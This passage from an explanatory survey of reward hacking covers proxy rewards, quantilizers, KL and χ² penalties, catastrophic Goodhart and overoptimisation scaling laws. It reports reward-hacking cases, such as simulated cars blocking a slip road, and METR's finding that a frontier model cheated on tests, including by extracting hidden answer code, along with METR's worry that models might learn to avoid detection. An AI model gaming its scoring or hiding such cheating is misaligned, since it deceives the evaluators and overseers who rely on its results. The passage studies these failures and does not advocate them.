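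Errors in a simulator cause a similar problem, because a policy that does well in simulation may do badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to this case. If two models of an environment rank randomised policies differently, and neither makes all policies equally good, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Unlike for rewards, there is no general guarantee that this can be avoided on a finite set of policies.

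The possible error depends heavily on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the simulator's probability for any result of an action is within one percentage point of the truth, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If the simulator and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies' returns can't be more than about 0.83 in both. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and that limit is about 50. The simulator is just as accurate, but its small errors build up over a longer period.

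### Rewards as incomplete contracts

No employment contract covers everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the rewards designers give AI systems are incomplete for many of the same reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Current methods can't teach some of what they want. Designers may also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. On this view, gaps in a reward are normal, and the practical task is to choose the best incomplete reward.

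Economists have found that the best incomplete contract may give weak incentives for things that are easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Paying mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might need a smaller reward for speed, because consideration for other drivers is harder to reward reliably.

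A teacher on a fixed salary may still teach well out of professional pride, but a system trained only on its reward has nothing comparable to guide it. Halving the recommender's whole reward would leave its ranking of policies unchanged. A weaker reward helps only if another term in the objective counteracts it, such as a reward for considerate driving or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

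Another idea from economics is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of their decisions. For a news feed, this would mean rewarding the algorithm for everything that matters to the company, including its reputation and its users' long-term loyalty, instead of just clicks. This would bring the proxy reward closer to the company's true reward, but it would do less for people whose interests don't affect the company's profits.

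Human contracts also work because people read them alongside unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms. Suppose a worker is paid for every box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it, knowing that anyone who breaks it might have to pay for it, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. A robot with the same reward would knock it over, because its reward doesn't account for the vase.

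Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible wouldn't give it this understanding. If the boxes held medical equipment for dying patients, most people would accept a broken vase, unless perhaps the vase was sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can work out what a community's norms require in each situation. Their paper proposes a research programme but doesn't provide a working method. A current language model could probably predict that the owner would be upset about the vase, but a reward based only on boxes gives it no reason to act on that prediction.

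### Updating the reward as people see the results

If gaps are unavoidable, designers can plan to fix them. In the four-attribute recommender, rewarding revenue and engagement worked well until all four attributes reached 5, so the designers could have switched the system off at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a general method. People reward the attributes that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources, check the results at regular intervals, and then keep the reward, change it or stop the system. Near the current state, any increase in such a reward is guaranteed to raise welfare.

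The guarantee has several conditions. The system must not waste anything, so it may lower diversity only as far as it needs to for more revenue or engagement. Without this condition, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the reward. People also need to know which attributes matter most at the moment, including those left out of the reward because they were too hard to measure.

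Another approach forbids the system from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy reward is then a gain in welfare, provided that the reward values the other attributes as people do. But in the example, the recommender would stay at 16, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units and the remaining 2 can't raise revenue and engagement any further.

Combining the two methods works better. At each stage, the designers reward one attribute that adds a lot of welfare per unit of resources and one that adds little, and hold the others fixed. They might start with revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5 and raise welfare to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would raise it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach leads to the best feasible state when welfare and resource use are suitably smooth and curved, as they are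 here. But it is hard for designers to hold everything else fixed, because they can't list everything that people value.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A system can allow for possible mistakes in its reward before people notice them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which the written reward would have produced good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. The system can then avoid states where the plausible true rewards differ widely.

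Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on roads and grass, with a reward of −1 for each step on a road and −3 for each step on grass. All other terrain scores 0, because none appears in the tests. The robot then reaches a frozen pond. It can cross in one step or take five steps around it by road. If it takes its reward literally, it crosses, because 0 is better than −5.

Suppose the robot thinks the true value of a step on ice is either 0 or −20. The tests had no ice, so the designer would have been equally likely to write the same reward in either case, and the robot learns nothing about ice from that reward. If the robot initially gave the two values equal probability, the expected value of crossing is −10, and it goes around. If it gave −20 only a 20% probability, the expected value is −4, and it crosses. A more cautious robot that planned for the worst plausible reward would go around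 in both cases, but it might also refuse to cross a safe new footbridge.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. The survey also describes asking the user about the states where the system is most uncertain, which should reduce the drawbacks of excessive caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments, such as driving in different weather. A designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them by treating each reward as another piece of evidence. The designer therefore doesn't have to find a single reward that works everywhere.

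*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in the training environment. This assumption is reasonable for the frozen pond, which is new to everyone, but much less so for a recommender whose designers tested it on clicks and never noticed what it did to the community. If they approved harmful behaviour during testing, the method would treat their approval as evidence that the behaviour was good.

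### Repairing a reward from comparisons

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the written reward, then ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction, add it to the reward, and repeat the process with the corrected reward. They don't assume that the written reward works well anywhere.

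When people disagree with the reward, the correction could raise the score of what they preferred or lower the score of what they rejected. The method favours lowering, because most reward hacking comes from scoring something too highly. Where people agree with the reward, the method favours leaving the scores unchanged. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still correct a reward that scores good behaviour too low.

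The researchers tested it on simulations of four tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars on a motorway and watering tomatoes in a grid world. The flawed insulin reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and the flawed traffic reward led the cars to block a slip road so that others couldn't join. Repairing the rewards did at least as well by the end of training as every rival method, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons. It also beat the reference policy on all four tasks.

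But each result averages only three training runs, and the people were simulated by programs that had access to the true reward and made occasional random errors. On the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair hadn't removed every flaw.

The method has two guarantees, each for a different version. In a version that explores more widely than the one used in the experiments, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee assumes that the true reward of a whole sequence of events is a weighted sum of known features. In the version used in the experiments, once a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is provably at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee assumes that people compare every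 possible pair of outcomes from the two policies and judge perfectly by how far each outcome falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The five recommender policies show that this second guarantee does not ensure the best available policy. Suppose current practice, A, is the reference policy and raters judge policies by mean welfare. With no cap on complaints, the system first picks E. The raters prefer A, so the repair lowers E's score below A's. The system then picks D, which the raters prefer to A, and the process stops at the best of the five policies. With a cap of 4 complaints, the system picks C, which the raters also prefer to A, so the process stops there even though B is better. If the raters all came from group 2, they would reject C and the system would move on to B, whereas raters from group 1 alone would accept C.

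## Keeping a policy close to a trusted one

Designers usually check a proxy reward against behaviour they have already seen, such as current practice or an earlier model's responses. This gives them some reason to trust the proxy on that behaviour, but its scores for unfamiliar behaviour may be badly wrong. Keeping a policy close to the checked behaviour reduces the damage those errors can do. The KL penalty in RLHF applies this idea, but other measures of closeness offer very different protection.

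In the three-premise argument, closeness acts as another constraint, with the usual trade-off between a smaller ε and a larger κ.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to a system that maximises its reward. It uses a proxy reward, a fraction q and a reference policy that chooses partly at random. The quantilizer ranks the reference policy's options by proxy reward and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's choices. It then picks among those at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy. With q at 100% it copies the reference policy, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

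Let p(a) be the probability of option a under the reference policy, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer gives each option a probability of at most p(a)/q, so its expected harm satisfies

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × the reference policy's expected harm

The designer doesn't need to know which options are harmful. The reference policy only has to choose them rarely enough.

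Suppose the recommender's reference policy picks one of the earlier policies at random each day, with probability 50% for A, 30% for B, 19.9% for D and 0.1% for E. It never picks C. Harm is again the total welfare that groups lose compared with current practice. E's harm is 12, and A, B and D cause none, so the reference policy's expected harm is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012.

| q | Days on E | Proxy reward | Mean welfare | Expected harm |
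|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 4.60 | 3.69 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6.20 | 5.38 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 8.01 | 5.95 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 10% | 8.20 | 5.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 8.40 | 4.00 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.00 | −4.00 | 12 |

Expected harm equals the bound in every row because the only harmful policy also has the highest proxy reward. Mean welfare peaks when q is 20%. Below that, the system raises its proxy reward only by replacing D with E. A designer who couldn't see the welfare column could still use the bound to choose q. If they would accept an expected harm of at most 0.1, q would have to be at least 12%.

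The bound covers a single choice. A system that made ten choices in a row, each with a q of 10%, could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. To keep the original bound, the system would have to rank whole sequences of actions, which is much harder.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Few proxies are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires much less. It calls a proxy r-correlated if the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

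One of their examples is a motorway task like the one in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests, where self-driving cars blocked a slip road. The proxy is average speed, which is a reasonable guide to how short journeys are as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Blocking the slip road raises the average speed by keeping the motorway clear. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it has almost no effect on the correlation.

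The recommender's proxy has the same weakness. Its correlation with mean welfare is 0.91 across the reference policy's days, even though the proxy scores E above every other policy. A company that checked 100 days would have about a 90% chance of never seeing E, in which case it would estimate the correlation at around 0.93. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence about anything the reference policy rarely does.

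### A guarantee of improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem combines the correlation with a measure of closeness. For any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits,

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy. Each is divided by σ, the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy, to show how large the gain is compared with the reward's normal variation. The last term contains the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. This is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair by the reference policy's, averaging these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. It is zero when the policies are identical.

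The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part. The leftover part has a variance of 1 − r² in standardised units, and moving away from the reference policy can raise it by at most the square-root term. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

A worse proxy is not more useful, although the factor 1/r makes it seem so. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the standardised proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and that the largest possible guarantee at a given distance shrinks as r falls.

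In the recommender example, σ_proxy is 1.91, σ_true is 1.75, r is 0.905 and √(1 − r²) is 0.425. With q at 20%, the proxy reward rises from 4.60 to 8.01, or 1.78 standard deviations. The system follows D and E five times as often as the reference policy does, so χ² is 4 and the square-root term is 0.425 × 2 = 0.85. The guaranteed gain is (1.78 − 0.85)/0.905 = 1.03 standard deviations, or 1.80 points of mean welfare, and the actual gain is 2.26 points.

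With q at 0.1%, the system always follows E. The proxy gain is larger, at 2.82 standard deviations, but E is now 1,000 times as frequent, so χ² is 999 and the square-root term is 13.4. The theorem guarantees only that mean welfare will fall by no more than about 20.5 points, and it actually falls by 7.69.

Mean welfare can rise even when the bound is negative. With q at 0.5%, the theorem allows a fall of about 1.5 points, but mean welfare rises by 0.31.

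Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training the policy to maximise its proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). Staying with the reference policy gives a bound of zero, so a system that actually maximised this objective could never do worse than the reference policy, but it might not do better either. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a bound above zero.

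### Visits instead of actions, χ² instead of KL

The usual RLHF penalty compares the probabilities of actions, using the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues change both parts of this.

Comparing actions can miss small changes that add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of slipping from a safe state into a bad one that it can't leave, and a new policy has a 2% chance. In the safe state, the KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004. After 100 steps, though, the new policy has a 13% chance of still being safe, compared with 37% for the reference policy. Similarly, in a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time to save money, and the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

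Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses a policy that doubles a small chance of leaving a good state for a bad one. A penalty based on state visits directly counts the time spent in the bad state.

The two divergences also treat rare behaviour differently. If the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a million and the new policy gives it 1% of the time, the response has become 10,000 times as likely. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio and is about 0.08, while the χ² divergence uses the ratio itself and is about 100. A KL penalty may therefore barely discourage a model from occasionally giving responses that the reference policy almost never gives, even though the proxy is least trustworthy for those responses.

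For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits, so only the choice of divergence matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this to change as developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

### Tests on traffic, lockdowns, insulin and chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks, including the traffic and insulin problems and a pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules. The reference policies imitated a model of human driving, a standard insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. For RLHF, they started from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one in place of the true reward.

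The table shows the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
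| χ² penalty on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Policies trained without a penalty scored far below the reference policy on every task. The χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty on actions in every case, and the difference was largest for blood glucose, where the KL penalty on actions brought no improvement. On the pandemic task, however, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state.

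Staying close to the reference policy also limited improvement. On traffic and blood glucose, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but on the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. The best lockdown policies were probably too different from the reference policy to reach, so a large κ remained even after the penalty had dealt with the proxy's worst errors.

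The results also depended on the penalty's strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. On blood glucose, policies trained with the χ² penalty on state-action visits beat the reference policy at only three of the seven strengths tested. At the strongest setting, the trained policy scored −113.3, below the reference policy's −72.6, so a stronger penalty isn't always safer in practice. In RLHF, models trained with the χ² penalty beat the reference model at five of nine strengths, compared with two for KL.

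The chatbot's improvement was small. GPT-4o-mini chose the χ² model's responses over the reference model's 52.83% of the time in the median run. The median for the KL model was 51.50%, but one of its five runs fell to 11.93%.

None of these true rewards fully measures welfare. The pandemic reward, for instance, includes the political damage that decisions cause, which may matter more to a government than to the people under its lockdown.

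### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standardised units, with g for the proxy gain, the policy's worst possible gain in true reward is

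r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the recommender with q at 20%, this raises the guaranteed gain in mean welfare from 1.80 to 2.15 points, close to the actual 2.26. However, both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the newer bound gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain but can't be used to certify any additional policies.

Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows. If the recommender followed C for even one day, its χ² divergence from this reference policy would be infinite, and the worst correlated reward could make that day arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states that the reference policy never visits. That method can't calculate the visit ratios directly, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and derives the ratios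 from its output. They found that this network was undertrained, and that training it longer greatly reduced visits to those states. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they warn that the network may have missed some.

The new method's policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, since only the new method trained for the worst case. A more independent test used 1,000 possible true rewards, sampled at each of several correlations, for traffic and for the pandemic. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

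A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing from training, and missing features are a common reason that rewards go wrong.

The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier method because it uses the true reward to choose r, and a real designer can't see the true reward. They instead picked the r that gave the best worst-case return in each environment. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the proxy's correlation with the true reward is really r. If the real correlation is lower, the guarantee may fail.

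### When extreme errors are common

The KL penalty can fail even for a chatbot that gives single responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a response's proxy reward as its true reward plus an error. It considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above some size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows.

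Suppose the chance of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy could give such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. Or it could give responses with errors above a million 1 time in 100,000. The average proxy reward would again rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003.

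By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. Unless the true reward also has a heavy tail, the average true reward stays at about the reference policy's level, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the failure to improve the true reward. The theorem doesn't imply that the extreme responses harm anyone, though in practice they might.

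A light tail prevents this. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), both of the policies above would have a KL divergence of about 10. A χ² limit would also rule them out under the heavy tail, where their χ² divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. The χ² limit works as long as the proxy reward has finite variance. Without finite variance, the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is undefined.

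Quantilizers have a related problem. Kwa and colleagues study a system that samples from the reference policy but keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is the same as using a small q. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's level, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the true reward is unbounded, raising the threshold increases the average true reward without limit.

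Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy's errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 2 and a light tail. Even so, almost all the responses that score above a very high threshold on the proxy come from this middle range, so their average true reward can't rise above about 1.

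Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot with the larger one. The smaller model's scores and the larger model's scores for the chatbot's text looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring text. If a policy produced the best string from that search 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

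This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed too. The results are also weak evidence about much larger models, or about rewards that don't come from human comparisons. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails. A designer could cap a trading system's reward to remove the tail, but the system would then have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

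The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Even so, Kwa and colleagues think catastrophic Goodhart is likely in several situations, including when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it near a target. Once the proxy reward is already high, a system with a fixed KL limit may raise that reward more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

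### What closeness cannot supply

Every guarantee here compares the new policy with the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the new policy is close to the best one if the reference policy is, but a bad reference policy is still the standard for comparison. Under their definition, a recommender that raised mean welfare from −4 to −3.9 would not be hacking its reward, even if D was available with a mean welfare of 6.

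Measures of closeness also treat helpful and harmful changes alike. If the reference policy followed D on only one day in 1,000, following D every day would have a χ² divergence of 999, the same as switching to E. Adopting a good practice therefore requires a larger divergence when the practice is currently rare.

A quantilizer's bound offers little protection where harm is already common. Suppose the reference chatbot flatters users about their quarrels in 10% of conversations. With q at 10%, the bound allows up to ten times as much harm, so the quantilizer could flatter them in every conversation. A model that copied the reference chatbot exactly would still flatter users in 10% of conversations, and the people they quarrel with would be no better off.

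Staying close to a trusted policy can also allow new harm to people who are already doing badly. Suppose the reference policy follows A on half of all days and C on the other half. Mean welfare is 2 under A and 3 under C, and C also has the higher proxy reward, so the correlation between proxy reward and mean welfare is 1. The theorem guarantees that following C every day will raise mean welfare, in this case from 2.5 to 3. But while group 1's welfare rises from 5 to 8, group 2's falls from 0 to −2.

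A designer could catch this by calculating the correlation and the bound separately for each group. For group 2, the correlation is −1, so the proxy fails the definition before training starts. But the designer would need welfare data for each group and a reference policy that varies enough to show how the proxy relates to each group's welfare. If the company had followed C every day, the data would contain nothing to compare, and no other policy would count as close.

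## How much optimisation a fixed reward can bear

The quantilizer in the recommender example served users best when it pursued its proxy reward only partway. If trained systems behave the same way, an agent held below its full ability can serve people better than an unrestrained one.

### Larger models and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the models grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the models passed a certain size.

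In the motorway task, only the larger models blocked the slip road to raise the average speed. The smaller models let their cars join the main road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. A designer who tested only the smaller models would have had little warning that larger ones would block the slip road.

Whether the true reward fell seemed to depend on the kind of flaw in the proxy. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell with one of them. Four others replaced one measure with another, such as journey time with speed, and it fell with three of those. It also fell with the ninth, which measured speed only near the junction. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and model size is only one kind of ability. In Riverraid, one of the wrongly weighted proxies looked harmless when only size varied, but longer training on it first raised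 the true reward and then lowered it.

A fall in the true reward doesn't always mean that people are worse off. In the pandemic task, larger models imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but their true reward fell because it includes political cost.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

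They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

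Here α sets the early improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before this happened.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. Choosing the best of 148 responses gives a d of 2 and a gain of 1.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. With 22,000 responses, d is 3 and the gain falls back to 1.2. A designer who stopped at 148 responses would therefore lose only 4% of the peak gain.

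Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. But a simple quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for one exact formula.

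In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and true reward. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models hack their rewards more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, while Pan and colleagues varied size by factors of 100 to 10,000. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

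The "true" reward in these curves was a model's score, so the experiments couldn't measure another source of error, the difference between what human raters choose and what is good for people.

### Why the curve turns, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The visit counts of all possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy's return rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rise at first. When training reaches a side of the shape, it has to continue along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

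Suppose a recommender can show each user up to four tutorials and four debates a day. The proxy reward is 2 points per tutorial and 1 per debate. In case 1, a tutorial is worth 2 to users and a debate is worth -1. In case 2, a tutorial is worth 0.4 and a debate 2.2. Both true rewards are 53 degrees from the proxy, on opposite sides of it.

| Stage of training | Tutorials | Debates | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
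|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutorials reach their limit | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| End | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 10.4 |

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's length. Here the length is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24, and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains only 1, so training stops when tutorials reach their limit. Compared with continuing, this leaves users 2 points better off in case 1 but 4.4 points worse off in case 2. The designer can't tell which case applies from the proxy and the angle alone, so the rule guards against the possibility that further training would harm users.

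In tests on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Like the χ² guarantee, the rule needs a measure of the proxy's accuracy from another source, such as expert judgements of the true reward. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may offer no protection in the worst case.

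### How far preference data can take a model

More data makes a proxy more accurate, so it should support more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people compare M pairs of responses and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, then

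gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Taking p as 1, which is the most favourable case, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. It also raises the largest useful K from 8.7 to 13.3. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL limit in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

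The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests that used a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted much better than formulas with growth in proportion to the amount of data or to its square root.

The theorem also shows that optimisation need not become harmful. With suitably chosen comparisons and a well-built proxy, even a policy with unlimited K has an expected gain of at least about 71% of the ceiling when M is very large. In this model, the harm that restraint prevents comes from a badly built proxy rather than from optimisation itself.

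### Cheating by a frontier model

Recent models also exploit flawed scoring. METR measures an AI agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

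| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

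A score that counts cheating as success is a proxy for doing the task as intended, and in this test the two differed greatly. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This is consistent with more capable agents finding more flaws, but one model doesn't establish a trend. METR believes that prompts and task instructions affect how often models cheat, and the test didn't measure whether more training made the cheating worse.

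A designer who planned to stop optimising when cheating increased would need to be able to detect the cheating. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

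### How much a safe reward has to convey

Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, and designers could usually correct the reward afterwards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what could happen with a far more capable agent whose reward is fixed before it learns about its environment.

In the model, an outcome is everything that happens, such as the full record of prompts, data and logs that an AI agent encounters while maintaining the software for an electricity grid. The objective is called consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

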